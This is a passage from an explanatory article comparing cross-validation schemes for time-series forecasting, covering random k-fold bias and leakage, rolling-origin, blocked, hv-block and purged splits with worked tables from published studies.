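| 0.3 | 24% | 33% | 1.3% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 33% | 94% | 8% |

Each entry is the probability of choosing the worse candidate. With extra optimism of 0.3, random 5-fold is biased towards the worse candidate but still chooses it less often than the unbiased final block does. The two methods are equally reliable when u = (1 − 1/√5)D, or about 0.55D. This threshold does not depend on the length of the series, because more data reduce the noise of both methods in the same proportion.

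When the extra optimism is larger than D, the real difference between the candidates, more data make random 5-fold more likely to choose wrongly. At 2,000 rows it picks the worse candidate 94% of the time.

The model also helps explain the results of Cerqueira and colleagues. When two candidates have nearly equal forecast errors, D is small, so even slight noise or unequal optimism can reverse their order. Wrong choices are then common, but each adds only D to the forecast error. In a pool with many near-ties, every reasonable validation method will therefore have a low success rate and small losses.

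Random k-fold has much less of an advantage over rolling-origin validation that tests most of the series. If the analyst divides 200 rows into six blocks and tests the last five in turn, rolling-origin validation covers about 167 forecasts. Assuming that each forecast contributes equally, its noise is only 9% larger than that of random 5-fold. Rolling-origin validation therefore becomes the more reliable choice once the bias reaches about 9% of D, instead of 55%.

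Another drawback of that form of validation is that its early models train on few rows. The next table compares two linear regressions in which each coefficient adds roughly 1/n of the noise variance to the forecast error when the model trains on n rows. The small model has 2 coefficients and misses some structure, which adds 0.05 to its error. The large model has 12 coefficients and misses no structure. The table sets the noise variance to 1 and leaves out leakage.

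| Use of the 300 rows | Rows in training | Error of small model | Error of large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final fit | 300 | 1.057 | **1.040** |
| Random 5-fold | 240 | 1.058 | **1.050** |
| Rolling-origin, six blocks | 50 to 250 | **1.068** | 1.110 |

The large model forecasts better when trained on all 300 rows, and random 5-fold ranks it first. Rolling-origin validation ranks the small model first because the large one does badly when trained on 50 or 100 rows. Choosing the small model gives a selection loss of 1.6%. Starting the tests later would correct the ranking here, but averaging fewer forecasts would bring back some of the noise.

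The conditions during a test period also add noise. If the last 25% of the data is one long economic expansion, every forecast in it favors candidates suited to expansions, and testing more forecasts from the same expansion would not help. The calculation above leaves this out because it treats forecast errors as independent, so it understates the disadvantage of a single test period for series that pass through distinct regimes.

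### Tuning the same model both ways

The cleanest way to measure this loss would be to tune the same model by random k-fold and by time-ordered validation, refit it on the same data with each set of selected hyperparameters, and compare the forecasts on a later period. Few recent experiments do this. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* tuned each model under three time-aware schemes but not under random k-fold. The chosen depth of its boosted trees ranged from 3 to 7 across those schemes, so a selected hyperparameter can vary considerably even among time-aware schemes. For models trained on many series at once, *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* found that the split with slightly better error estimates did not lead to the best forecasts.

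In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) trained the same models with random and with time-ordered validation sets and tested them on later data. The random sets led to better forecasts even though the data drifted, partly because they left more of the most recent rows for training.

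## What happens when the data drift or are sampled densely?

Random k-fold reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the ordinary single series in the large experiments. It can do much worse on data recorded every second and on data whose patterns change over time.

### One record per second

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* uses 3,887,002 records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker, taken once a second during steady cruising between August 2024 and June 2025. The models predict fuel flow in litres per hour from the ship's speed, its draft (how deep the hull sits), and the wind, waves and swell. They do not use past fuel flow as an input, because a voyage planner would not have it.

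The researchers first trained each model with default hyperparameters on a random 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%, as in one round of random 5-fold cross-validation. They then trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the last 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net are penalized linear regressions like the lasso, and XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Model | R², random | R², chronological | RMSE, random | RMSE, chronological |
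|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77.2 | 65.0 |
| Lasso | 0.79 | 0.82 | 79.1 | 68.4 |
| Elastic net | 0.71 | 0.72 | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17.4 | 187.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23.1 | 169.0 |

A negative R² means that a model did worse than always predicting the average of the test data. Anyone choosing by the random split would pick the random forest, which made the largest errors on later data. Its RMSE on those data was 187.8, against 65.0 for ridge regression, a selection loss of 189%. The random split understated the forest's error by a factor of almost 11 and slightly overstated ridge's. Repeating the shuffle would not have revealed the problem, because the standard deviation of each model's RMSE over ten random splits was below 0.08.

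After a random split, nearly every test record has a near-duplicate in the training set, recorded one second earlier or later, and a flexible model can reproduce that duplicate's fuel flow. A calculation shows how much the sampling rate matters. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around a constant level with variance 1, and the correlation between two values halves for every ten minutes between them. There are two candidate models. One copies the nearest training value, which is one step away, and the other always predicts the mean.

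| Time between records | Validation error of copying | Validation error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 1.97 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 0.13 | 1 |
| 1 second | 0.002 | 1 |

For a forecast one day ahead, copying has an error of 2.00 and the mean has an error of 1 at any sampling rate, so the mean is the better choice. Random k-fold picks the mean when records are daily or hourly, but picks copying when they are taken every minute or second. This fits the researchers' view that random splitting does comparatively little harm with the daily reports many ships file at noon.

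The ship models did not have the date as an input, but other inputs could indicate the time. Draft changes only between port calls, and the researchers interpolated the wave data from an hourly weather reconstruction. A combination of draft, wave height and swell direction could identify a stretch of one voyage, and a deep tree could separate that stretch from the rest. The study did not test this explanation directly. A linear model with a few dozen coefficients and 3.1 million training rows cannot do the same, since no single row has much effect on its predictions. Ridge's RMSE was 77.1 on its training rows and 77.2 on the random test rows, so the near-duplicates gave it almost no advantage.

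Leakage explains why the tree models scored so well on the random split, but not all of their failure on later data. The ship's draft took several values in the training data but stayed at 5.995 metres throughout the chronological test period. Both tree methods relied heavily on draft, and their predictions cannot go beyond the range of fuel flows in the training data. A formula with three coefficients, based on the ship's draft and the cube of its speed, had an RMSE of 86.1 on the same period, about half that of the default tree models. The data cover one ship for less than a year, and the researchers note that more ships and seasons might narrow or reverse the gap between trees and linear models.

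Random splits are common in this field. The researchers list 11 earlier studies of ships with frequent sensor readings. Ten used random splits, though two of those also tested on whole voyages. One of the ten reported an R² of 0.998 from 4.4 days of one-second records.

### Tuning the ship models without shuffling

Because the researchers tuned hyperparameters only under unshuffled schemes, the study shows a reversal between model classes and does not measure how well random k-fold tunes a model. The three schemes were:

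- blocked 5-fold
- a form of rolling-origin validation with five growing windows, each using its first 80% for training and its last 20% for validation
- three separate periods, each using its first 90% for training and its last 10% for validation.

With three sets of inputs, each model had nine tuning runs. The selected ridge penalty was 1,000, the strongest available, in all nine, although with millions of rows that is practically no penalty. The lasso penalty was between 3.79 and 10 under blocked 5-fold and rolling-origin validation, but as low as 0.001 under separate periods. The random forest's selected settings left it nearly unconstrained under every scheme. XGBoost's settings varied most, in both the number of trees (321 to 400) and their depth.

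The researchers refitted each tuned model on all the training data and tested it on the last 20% of the records. Each cell below gives the validation RMSE followed by the RMSE on that last 20%, for models using the ship's speed over ground. Bold marks the lowest validation error under each scheme.

| Model | Blocked 5-fold | Rolling-origin | Separate periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 98.2 → 65.1 | 109.8 → 65.1 | 157.0 → 65.1 |
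| Lasso | **94.7** → 70.1 | **100.8** → 71.8 | 152.7 → 67.1 |
| Elastic net | 96.3 → 67.8 | 103.9 → 71.6 | 94.8 → 70.8 |
| Random forest | 110.6 → 113.6 | 113.7 → 127.9 | 82.9 → 114.3 |
| XGBoost | 104.2 → 161.4 | 109.8 → 90.0 | **72.8** → 131.9 |

Among these five models, blocked 5-fold and rolling-origin validation both select the lasso, with selection losses of 8% and 10%. Validation on the separate periods selects XGBoost, whose error on later data is twice that of ridge. Every validation record in that scheme came after its training records, so respecting the time order did not prevent a bad choice. Each validation period was short and immediately followed its training data, so conditions probably had little time to change.

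The researchers attribute the range in XGBoost's later error, from 90 to 161, entirely to the choice of validation scheme. But the differences in mean squared error reported with their significance tests imply errors of about 119, 94 and 96 for the same three XGBoost models, instead of 161, 90 and 132. The same calculation reproduces the random forest's errors exactly. Some of the spread may therefore come from randomness in refitting XGBoost. The comparison between model classes is more secure, because ridge had a significantly lower squared error than each tree method under every scheme and set of inputs.

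### Eight industrial datasets

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) tested whether random splits change model rankings on a wider range of data. They assembled eight datasets with timestamps, four from Kaggle competitions and four from a large technology company. The tasks include predicting house prices, loan defaults, grocery delivery times and air temperature. Few earlier datasets would have allowed this test. Of the 100 they reviewed, they judged that 53 might contain drift, but only 15 came with timestamps.

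They made three random splits and three time-ordered splits of each dataset, with the same numbers of training, validation and test rows. They then compared XGBoost with three neural network methods, running each 15 times per split with different random seeds. The ranking of the methods changed with the type of split. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost's advantage over the networks was larger on random test sets than on time-ordered ones.

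The paper shows these margins only in a plot, but its main results show how XGBoost compares on the benchmark's standard time-ordered test sets. The network in this table uses a richer encoding of numerical inputs than a plain network does. A lower RMSE or a higher AUC is better.

| Dataset | Measure | XGBoost | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | RMSE | **0.2419** | 0.2438 |
| Grocery delivery time | RMSE | **0.5468** | 0.5527 |
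| Air temperature | RMSE | **1.4671** | 1.5177 |
| Restaurant cooking time | RMSE | 0.4823 | **0.4812** |
| Home insurance | AUC | 0.9601 | **0.9621** |
| Shopping offers | AUC | 0.5763 | **0.5957** |

These are the six datasets on which random testing overstated XGBoost's performance. On time-ordered tests, XGBoost leads on three and trails on three, and its largest lead is 3.3%.

Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to drift and may exploit temporal leakage in random splits. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a random split changes the training, validation and test data together. They also compare types of model, each tuned separately, so their results do not show whether tuning XGBoost with random validation would lead to a worse tree depth.

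Retrieval models, which base each prediction on similar training rows, also did worse than expected. Two of them had beaten strong boosted trees on earlier benchmarks, but on the time-ordered tests their average ranks were 5.6 and 6.0, behind a plain neural network at 5.0. These models benefit from near-duplicates in the training data and lose that benefit when the test period comes later. But the new datasets also have many more inputs, some noisy or strongly correlated with each other, which may make useful neighbours harder to find.

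### Training lag and the gain from a random validation set

Cai and Ye used the same eight datasets when they got better forecasts from random validation sets. They kept the latest data as the test set throughout and changed only how they divided the earlier data between training and validation. The benchmark trains on the older part of that data and validates on the newer part. When Cai and Ye divided it at random instead, performance on the test set improved by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods, measured as the rise in AUC or the fall in RMSE. Every method improved on average.

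Part of this gain comes from training on some of the newest rows, which the benchmark's split reserves entirely for validation. The training lag is the time between the end of the training data and the test period. Suppose there are 100 weeks of data and the target rises by one unit a week. A tree trained on weeks 1 to 80, with the date as an input, predicts roughly the week-80 level for week 101 and is about 21 units too low. A random 80/20 split leaves most of the final weeks in the training set, so a tree trained on it is only about one unit too low.

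Refitting the chosen model on all 100 weeks would also remove the lag. This is awkward with neural networks, because early stopping needs a validation set that the final model has not trained on.

To separate the effects, Cai and Ye compared four time-ordered splits using three neural network methods.

| Change to the split | Average effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on rows closer to the test period, with the same validation set | +1.62% |
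| Make the gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and testing, with the same training set | +0.59% |
| Validate on data from before the training period instead of after it | −0.91% |

The 1.62% measures how much training lag hurts performance. The 0.59% measures the effect of what they call validation bias. A validation set close to the training period is easier to predict than the more distant test period, so it favors models suited to conditions unlike those in the test period. The 0.91% measures how much validating backwards in time hurts performance. This loss is smaller than the gain from removing the lag, so using the oldest data for validation can be worthwhile if it frees the newest data for training.

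The split they finally recommend trains right up to the test period, validates on the oldest data, and makes the time gap in validation similar to the one in testing. Its average gain over the benchmark's split was 2.18%, practically the same as the random split's 2.17%. The gain therefore didn't require shuffling, and most of it probably came from training on recent data.

The average also hides large differences between datasets. The next table, calculated from the scores in the paper, gives the effect of the random split on XGBoost and on TabM, a neural network method that combines several networks.

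| Dataset | XGBoost | TabM |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping offers | +7.6% | +6.4% |
| House prices | +7.2% | +6.5% |
| Air temperature | +0.9% | +1.2% |
| Restaurant cooking time | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Driving time | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| Home insurance | +0.2% | +0.4% |
| Grocery delivery time | −0.2% | +0.5% |
| Loan default | −2.0% | −3.1% |

Without the shopping offers and house prices datasets, the average effect would be about −0.1% for both methods. According to Cai and Ye, these two datasets also have the most uneven sampling over time. The average gain across all the datasets is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a random validation set on another dataset.

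Random validation may have chosen badly on the loan data. XGBoost's AUC was 0.8452 with the random split and 0.8644 with the recommended one. For LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, the AUCs were 0.8334 and 0.8599. Both splits allow training on recent data, so training lag does not explain the difference. Leakage may have favored the wrong hyperparameters or too many trees, but the two splits also train on different rows, which could affect the results.

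The random split made the results much less stable. It raised the standard deviation of the test scores by an average of 154% over the benchmark's split, compared with 17% for the recommended split. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the random split because its figure pools 15 random seeds on each of three shuffles, whereas the time-ordered splits vary only by seed. But an analyst who shuffles once still faces the extra variation and can't know whether that shuffle was lucky.

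All of these results come from a single random split. Random k-fold averages over k validation sets, so it depends less on any one shuffle. With both random k-fold and rolling-origin validation, the final model is usually refit on all the data, which removes the training lag, so the 1.62% gain favors neither method.

### Choosing a model when a relation fades

Drift alone can make validation choose the wrong candidate. Suppose an input x has variance 1 and the target equals a times x plus noise with variance 1. The coefficient a falls steadily from 1 at the start of the data to 0 at the end, and stays at 0 afterwards. One candidate fits a single coefficient for x, and the other ignores x and predicts the mean. With plenty of data, their expected squared errors are as follows.

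| Error measured by | Candidate using x | Candidate ignoring x |
|---|---|---|
| Random k-fold | **1.08** | 1.33 |
| Blocked k-fold, six blocks | **1.12** | 1.33 |
| Rolling-origin validation, six blocks | **1.13** | 1.23 |
| Validation on the last sixth only | 1.25 | **1.01** |
| Forecasts after the end of the data | 1.25 | **1.00** |

In random k-fold, the candidate that uses x has a fitted coefficient of about 0.5 on x, which helps over the history as a whole but harms forecasts once x is no longer informative. Random k-fold selects this candidate, with a selection loss of 25%. Blocked k-fold and rolling-origin validation also select it because they too average over years when x was informative. Only validation on the most recent block ranks the candidates correctly, and it would be less reliable with few rows or if the change were temporary.

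Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, studied this trade-off by simulating autoregressions whose coefficients changed slowly. He controlled the type and strength of the change and compared eight validation schemes with validation on the final block. Cross-validation gave the most accurate error estimates when the series were stationary. The errors in its estimates grew fastest as the drift became stronger, and time-ordered schemes could then have both lower bias and lower variance, especially when the coefficients changed without repeating in cycles. Under very strong drift, validation on the final block gave the least variable estimates.

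Random cross-validation often had the largest bias and variance of all the schemes, and blocked versions usually did as well or better. Schnaubelt explains the results by two opposing effects. Older data introduce bias because the process has changed, but using fewer data makes the fitted model less accurate.

He repeated the comparison on daily prices from 1990 to 2015 for all companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, using a model that looks for relative mispricing between stocks. Random cross-validation again gave the worst error estimates and time-ordered schemes the best. The difference was around 10% of the estimated error, far smaller than the gap for the tree models in the ship example.

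Schnaubelt considers low variance desirable for model selection and low bias important for estimating error. By that standard, random cross-validation is a poor choice for selection under drift. But variance is only an indirect measure of selection quality, since noise common to all candidates cancels when they are compared. A stable estimate can also rank candidates wrongly, as random k-fold does in the fading relation above, however much data it has. The simulations show that drift makes selection by random k-fold riskier, but they do not measure the selection loss.

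Time-ordered validation does not always give the more accurate error estimate on drifting data. In *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction*, Doll, Liesch and colleagues (2026) studied weekly groundwater levels at 100 wells in the German state of Brandenburg, half of them non-stationary. Two kinds of neural network predicted each level from the previous 52 weeks of weather, without using past groundwater levels. Blocked k-fold gave the most representative error estimates overall. Validation on a single final block, the usual practice in the field, gave the most uncertain estimates.

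One likely reason is that a single final block may contain a dry period unlike any in the training data. The effect of rainfall on groundwater may also stay fairly constant while the levels themselves rise or fall, so training on later data would give a model little unfair advantage. Doll and colleagues did not test random k-fold, and they compared error estimates, not the forecasts of the models each method would choose.

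## Which validation splits suit forecasting, and what does each cost?

The alternatives to random k-fold differ in whether they train on data later than the validation rows, how close the training rows come to the validation rows, and how much of the series they use for validation. The strips below show one round of each of seven splits on the same table of 20 rows, numbered in order of target time. In each strip, t marks a training row, V a validation row, x a row removed for being too close to the validation rows, e a row removed as an extra precaution, and a dot an unused row.

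```
row                1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
final block        t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  V  V  V  V
growing window     t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  V  V  V  V  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
sliding window     .  .  .  .  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  V  V  V  V  .  .  .  .
repeated holdout   .  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  V  V  V  V  .  .  .  .  .
blocked k-fold     t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  V  V  V  V  t  t  t  t  t  t  t  t
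hv-block           t  t  t  t  t  t  x  x  V  V  V  x  x  t  t  t  t  t  t  t
purged k-fold      t  t  t  t  t  t  x  x  V  V  V  V  x  x  e  t  t  t  t  t
```

### Splits that train only on the past

Final-block holdout fits each candidate once, on rows 1 to 16, and validates it on rows 17 to 20. It needs the least computation of the splits and keeps later data out of training, but it produces few test forecasts. If all four forecasts start from the same origin, there is only one at each horizon. A longer block gives more forecasts, but Hewamalage and colleagues point out that it mixes very different tasks, because a one-step forecast depends mainly on short-term movements and a 400-step forecast mainly on trend and season. The block may also fall in an unusual phase, such as the Christmas season, and favor candidates that suit that phase.

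Rolling-origin validation tests a model on several periods. With a growing window and blocks of four rows, it trains on rows 1 to 4 and validates on rows 5 to 8, then trains on rows 1 to 8 and validates on rows 9 to 12, and so on up to row 20. This gives 16 validation rows from four periods. But the first model is trained on only four rows, and a penalty that suits four rows may not suit 20. Skipping that round leaves 12 validation rows.

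A sliding window drops the oldest rows as it moves, which keeps outdated rows out of training and every training set the same size. With an eight-row window, the training sets are rows 1 to 8, 5 to 12 and 9 to 16. But if the final model will train on all 20 rows, the scores come from models trained on less than half as much data, so a sliding window fits best when the deployed model will use one too. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, dropping old rows makes little difference to exponential smoothing, which already gives the distant past little weight, but may help machine learning models whose only inputs are lagged values. For short series, they suggest letting the window grow at first and slide later.

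The origin can also move one row at a time, but refitting at every origin from 4 to 19 takes 16 fits per candidate instead of four. Users of machine learning models more often retrain only occasionally and feed the fitted model new values as inputs in between. Validation should refit the model as often as the analyst plans to in real use, such as once a month.

Hu, Bispo and colleagues (2026), in *XGBoost meets INLA*, used a growing window to tune one-month-ahead wildfire forecasts for 278 Portuguese councils. Their records start in 2011, but the inputs reach back 36 months, so the first three years had no complete training rows. For each later validation year, they trained only on earlier years. They pooled the forecasts from all validation years and scored each set of hyperparameters once on the pool. They then refitted the model with the best set on data from 2011 to 2022 and forecast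 2023.

Pooling the forecasts from all years before computing RMSE can rank candidates differently from averaging each year's RMSE. If a candidate has an RMSE of 1 in one year and 7 in another year of equal length, the average is 4, but the pooled RMSE is 5. Pooling therefore gives more weight to a bad failure in one extreme year.

Suppose each round of repeated holdout trains on the ten rows before a random cut and validates on the four rows after it. The cut can then fall after any row from 10 to 16. Every training set has the same size, and several periods contribute to the score. But rows 1 to 10 are never used for validation, and rows 14 to 17 are each in the validation set for four of the seven possible cuts, while row 20, the most recent, is in it for only one. The score also depends on which cuts are drawn, so all hyperparameter candidates should be compared on the same cuts.

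### Splits that also train on later data

Blocked 5-fold cross-validation tests on all 20 rows and trains on 16 each time. However, it trains on data from after the test period, and the rows at the edges of each block have close neighbours in the training set.

Removing the training rows next to the test block reduces leakage at its edges. This requires contiguous test rows, because scattered ones have more neighbours to remove. In the random fold used earlier, with test rows 2, 8, 9 and 17, dropping two neighbours on each side would leave only rows 5, 12, 13, 14 and 20 for training.

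Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation in 1994. Like the leave-one-out method with a gap that Babii and colleagues describe, it tests one row at a time and drops h rows on each side from training. Racine's *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data* (2000) extended it to hv-block cross-validation, which validates on 2v + 1 consecutive rows. The strip above uses v = 1 and h = 2, which leaves 13 training rows.

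Racine made the change to improve model selection, not to correct optimistic error estimates. Shao showed in 1993 that leave-one-out does not reliably find the smallest correct model, however much data there is, and Racine showed that h-block has the same fault. When a model trains on n rows, a useless extra lag adds only about 1/n of the noise variance to its forecast error. The random difference between the validation scores of the models with and without the lag shrinks at the same rate, so adding data doesn't make the better model easier to identify. Racine therefore lets the validation set grow much faster than the training set. A useless lag raises the error more when there are fewer training rows, and the increase is easier to detect with more validation rows.

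Racine concluded that hv-block picks the best model with a probability that approaches 1 as the series grows. Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, found a mistake in the argument. Racine relied on Shao's proof, which requires every row to appear in equally many validation sets and every pair of rows to appear together equally often, and hv-block meets neither condition. With 20 rows and v = 1, row 1 appears in one validation set and row 10 in three. Rows 9 and 10 appear together twice, while rows 9 and 12 never do. In Racine's simulations, hv-block still did better than h-block in large samples, but whether its probability of picking the best model approaches 1 remains an open question. Zheng checked 64 later papers that cite Racine's and found the mistake repeated in ten and pointed out in none.

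The fault matters less for forecasting than for identifying the true model. One useless coefficient in a model trained on 1,000 rows raises squared error by about 0.1%. The remedy trains candidates on a small share of the data, and they may rank differently than they would if trained on all of it.

Purged k-fold handles labels that span several periods by removing every training row whose label overlaps in time with a label in the test block. Suppose each row's label is the total over three periods, starting with the row's own. The labels of test rows 9 to 12 then cover periods 9 to 14. The labels of rows 7, 8, 13 and 14 each include at least one of those periods, so all four rows leave the training set. Marcos López de Prado developed the method for finance, where a label may be the return over the following weeks. *The 7 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (López de Prado, 2017) lists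 leakage in cross-validation among seven common errors.

An embargo then removes more rows after the test block, usually a fixed percentage of the data, because the effects of events in the test period may continue for a while. A 5% embargo removes row 15 here, which leaves 11 rows in the training set. In a table of 1,000 rows, it would remove 50 rows after each test block.

A variant called combinatorial purged cross-validation tests several blocks at once. With six blocks tested two at a time, it makes 15 splits and tests each block five times, which gives five complete series of test forecasts instead of one. Comparing the series shows how much the results depend on the training data. But they all cover the same history, so they cannot show how a candidate would perform under a different history.

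### How wide the gap should be

A suitable gap depends on the horizon h, the label span s and the number of lags p. Here h is now measured from the forecast origin to the first period of the label, s is the number of periods the label covers, and the p lags are consecutive and end at the origin.

Before the test block, the analyst should remove rows whose labels would be incomplete at the first test row's forecast origin:

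rows to remove before the block = h + s − 2.

This formula does not include lags. A real forecaster also uses recent values both as training targets and as inputs, so this overlap is legitimate.

After the test block, every row comes from the future. To make sure that none of them contains a value from a test label, either as an input or in its own label, the analyst should remove

rows to remove after the block = h + s + p − 2.

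| Task | h | s | p | Remove before | Remove after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Value ten steps ahead | 10 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total of the next three periods | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total of the next seven days | 1 | 7 | 30 | 6 | 36 |

The purged example needs the third line if the model uses two lags. Purging and a 5% embargo remove rows 13 to 15, but row 16 still uses the value at time 14 as an input, and that value is part of row 12's label. An embargo set as a percentage can therefore be too short, so the analyst should check it against the lags.

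The second formula removes shared values but not correlated errors. If errors remain correlated, the gap after the block should extend until the correlation has faded. If the correlation at d steps is 0.9ᵈ, it first falls below 0.05 at 29 steps, which is longer than the whole 20-row table. The gap before the block doesn't need to be widened this way, because real forecasts can use those rows.

Mathematical results are little help in choosing the exact gap. According to Zheng's summary, some proofs require the gap to shrink toward zero as a share of the series as the series grows, while Burman, Chow and Nolan require a fixed share. Both conditions concern a series that grows without limit, so neither gives a gap for 200 rows. Rolling-origin validation is easier to set up correctly because it needs only the first formula.

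A gap between the training and validation data does not prevent leakage that happens before the split. Smoothing or normalizing the whole series before splitting it gives every training row some information about the future. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this also happens when analysts separate a series into trend, season and remainder before the split.

### Comparing the costs

| Split of the 20 rows | Fits per candidate | Rows tested | Training rows per fit |
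|---|---|---|---|
| Final-block holdout | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Rolling-origin, growing window | 4 | 16 | 4 to 16 |
| Rolling-origin, sliding window | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Repeated holdout, five cuts | 5 | at most 10 | 10 |
| Blocked 5-fold | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| h-block, h = 2 | 20 | 20 | 15 to 17 |
| hv-block, v = 1, h = 2 | 18 | 20 | 13 to 15 |
| Purged 5-fold with embargo | 5 | 20 | 11 to 14 |

Rolling-origin validation often takes less computation than you would expect from the number of rounds. Its four training sets here contain 40 rows in total, compared with 80 for blocked 5-fold, so a method whose running time is proportional to the number of rows takes half as long. Refitting at every origin raises the total to 184 rows.

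The h-block method fits each candidate once per row, so a search over 50 candidates and 1,000 rows takes 50,000 fits. Babii and colleagues describe testing only a random sample of the rows. With 50 test rows, the same search takes 2,500 fits. For least-squares models, *Feasible Cross-Validatory Model Selection for General Stationary Processes* (Racine, 1997) shows how to get exactly the same scores as the full method with far less calculation. Doubling the length of the series then doubles the work instead of quadrupling it.

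For small models, the length of the series usually matters more than computing time when choosing a split. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend rolling-origin validation unless the series is short, in which case they recommend k-fold, provided the analyst deals with non-stationarity and checks the residuals. They also argue that the type of non-stationarity matters. An analyst can remove a predictable trend or seasonal pattern and use k-fold on what remains. Estimating that pattern separately within each training set is safest, given their warning about leakage. For gradual drift, they favor validation at the end of the series. If an abrupt break comes after the data end, every split, including rolling-origin validation, will understate the error.

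Averaging scores over many periods also hides how a candidate did in each one. Keeping each period's score takes no extra computation and shows whether a candidate performs best throughout or only in the oldest or newest part of the data.

### Refitting and nested validation

After selection, the analyst should normally refit the chosen candidate on all the data, because even the last model trained during validation did not use the newest rows. Refitting adds those rows and removes the training lag that reduced accuracy in Cai and Ye's experiments. The refit should keep the selected hyperparameters, so if a sliding window of 200 days was selected, the final model should train on only the latest 200 days.

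Even without leakage, the winning candidate's validation score is an optimistic estimate of its future error, because the candidate won partly by luck. Nested validation therefore uses separate data for choosing and for testing. With the 20 rows, the analyst picks a candidate by inner rolling-origin validation on rows 1 to 16, refits it on those rows, and tests it once on rows 17 to 20. A fuller version adds an earlier outer test, choosing on rows 1 to 12 and testing on rows 13 to 16.

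The two outer rounds may select different hyperparameters, so their average error measures how well the whole tuning procedure forecasts rather than how well any one setting does. With 50 candidates and blocks of four rows, the fuller version takes 250 inner fits and two outer ones. Because the inner search takes nearly all the computation, many studies use a single holdout there.

Hu and colleagues used the simpler form, with 2023 as the only outer test year. Testing on one year can show whether the tuned model works at all, but it is weak evidence because wildfires vary so much.

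### Splitting across series

A global model learns from many series at once, such as the sales of every product in a shop. Users may need it to forecast sales of products that did not exist when it was trained. Time-only validation cannot test how well it does this, because every series in the validation period also appears in the training data.

Series-wise validation splits the data by both series and time. It might train on rows 1 to 16 of 70 products and validate on rows 17 to 20 of the other 30. The model may use the first 16 rows of a validation product as inputs, but not for fitting. All series should be cut at the same calendar date. If one series ends a year later than another, its extra rows can reveal the effects of a shock, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that came after the shorter series ended.

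*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* compared six versions of this split with a time-only split. The researchers tuned ten neural network architectures on 11 datasets with 5,776 series in total, trying 20 random settings for each architecture. They held back the last part of every series for the final test. In the main experiment, they also removed a random 30% of the series from the earlier data, so these series first appeared in the final test. In another run they kept all series throughout.

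The table gives the selection losses, averaged over the datasets and three random seeds. The unit is the mean absolute error divided by that of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier.

| Validation split | New series appear later | No new series appear |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 0.034 | **0.012** |
| One holdout of series | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Five holdouts of series | 0.020 | 0.020 |
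| Five random subsets of series (50% training, 20% test) | **0.016** | 0.020 |
| One bootstrap sample of series | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Five bootstrap samples of series | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 5-fold across series | 0.044 | 0.022 |

When new series appeared, the time-only split had a loss of about 4% of the best attainable error, and five of the six series-wise splits had smaller losses. When no new series appeared, the time-only split had the smallest loss, about 1.4% of the best attainable error. The best split is therefore the one that resembles the task, and an analyst who expects no new series gains nothing from holding some series out.

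The 5-fold split across series had the largest loss when new series appeared, which seems to contradict this. But the losses are not comparable across splits, because each split tuned its own versions of the ten models and the researchers measured each loss against the best of those versions. The errors of the selected models are comparable, and they averaged 0.883 for the time-only split, 0.877 for 5-fold across series, and between 0.857 and 0.864 for the other series-wise splits.

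Much of that advantage comes from the weather data, which contain only 21 series. On that dataset, the time-only split led to an error of 1.115, against 0.928 for the split into random subsets. Without it, the difference between those two splits shrinks from 0.026 to 0.009. The result also varied with the seed, and in one of the three runs the time-only split tied for the smallest selection loss, at 0.014.

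Five folds take about five times as much training as one. A single holdout of series did nearly as well as the best repeated split when new series appeared, so repeating the split may not be worth the extra training for large networks.

### Outcomes that are still incomplete

No fixed gap can work when the label span differs from row to row. For example, an insurer must estimate how much more it will pay on each open claim, but learns the total only when the claim settles, which may take months or many years. Avanzi, Richman and colleagues (2026) designed a validation scheme for this problem, called rolling settlement, in *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*.

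A random split by claim would train on final costs that nobody knew at the forecast origin. Splitting by accident date has the same problem, because a claim from an early accident may settle long after the origin. Rolling settlement instead divides the training period into equal intervals of calendar time and identifies the claims that had settled by the end of each. A neural network that needs final costs trains on claims settled in the first interval and predicts those that settle in the second. It then trains on claims settled in the first two intervals and predicts those that settle in the third.

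Avanzi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model revises its estimate step by step and receives a reward for accuracy. This model can learn from claims that are still open. For example, if the forecast origin is period 10, the ordinary network cannot train on a claim reported in period 5 and settled in period 12, but the reinforcement learning model can use the claim's history up to period 10 without knowing its final cost.

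The researchers used three intervals, which gave two rounds of validation. More intervals would have left too few settled claims in each. They chose the hyperparameters that brought the predicted total liability closest to the actual total, because an insurer cares most about that sum. They then retrained on the full training period and tested on the claims still open at its end.

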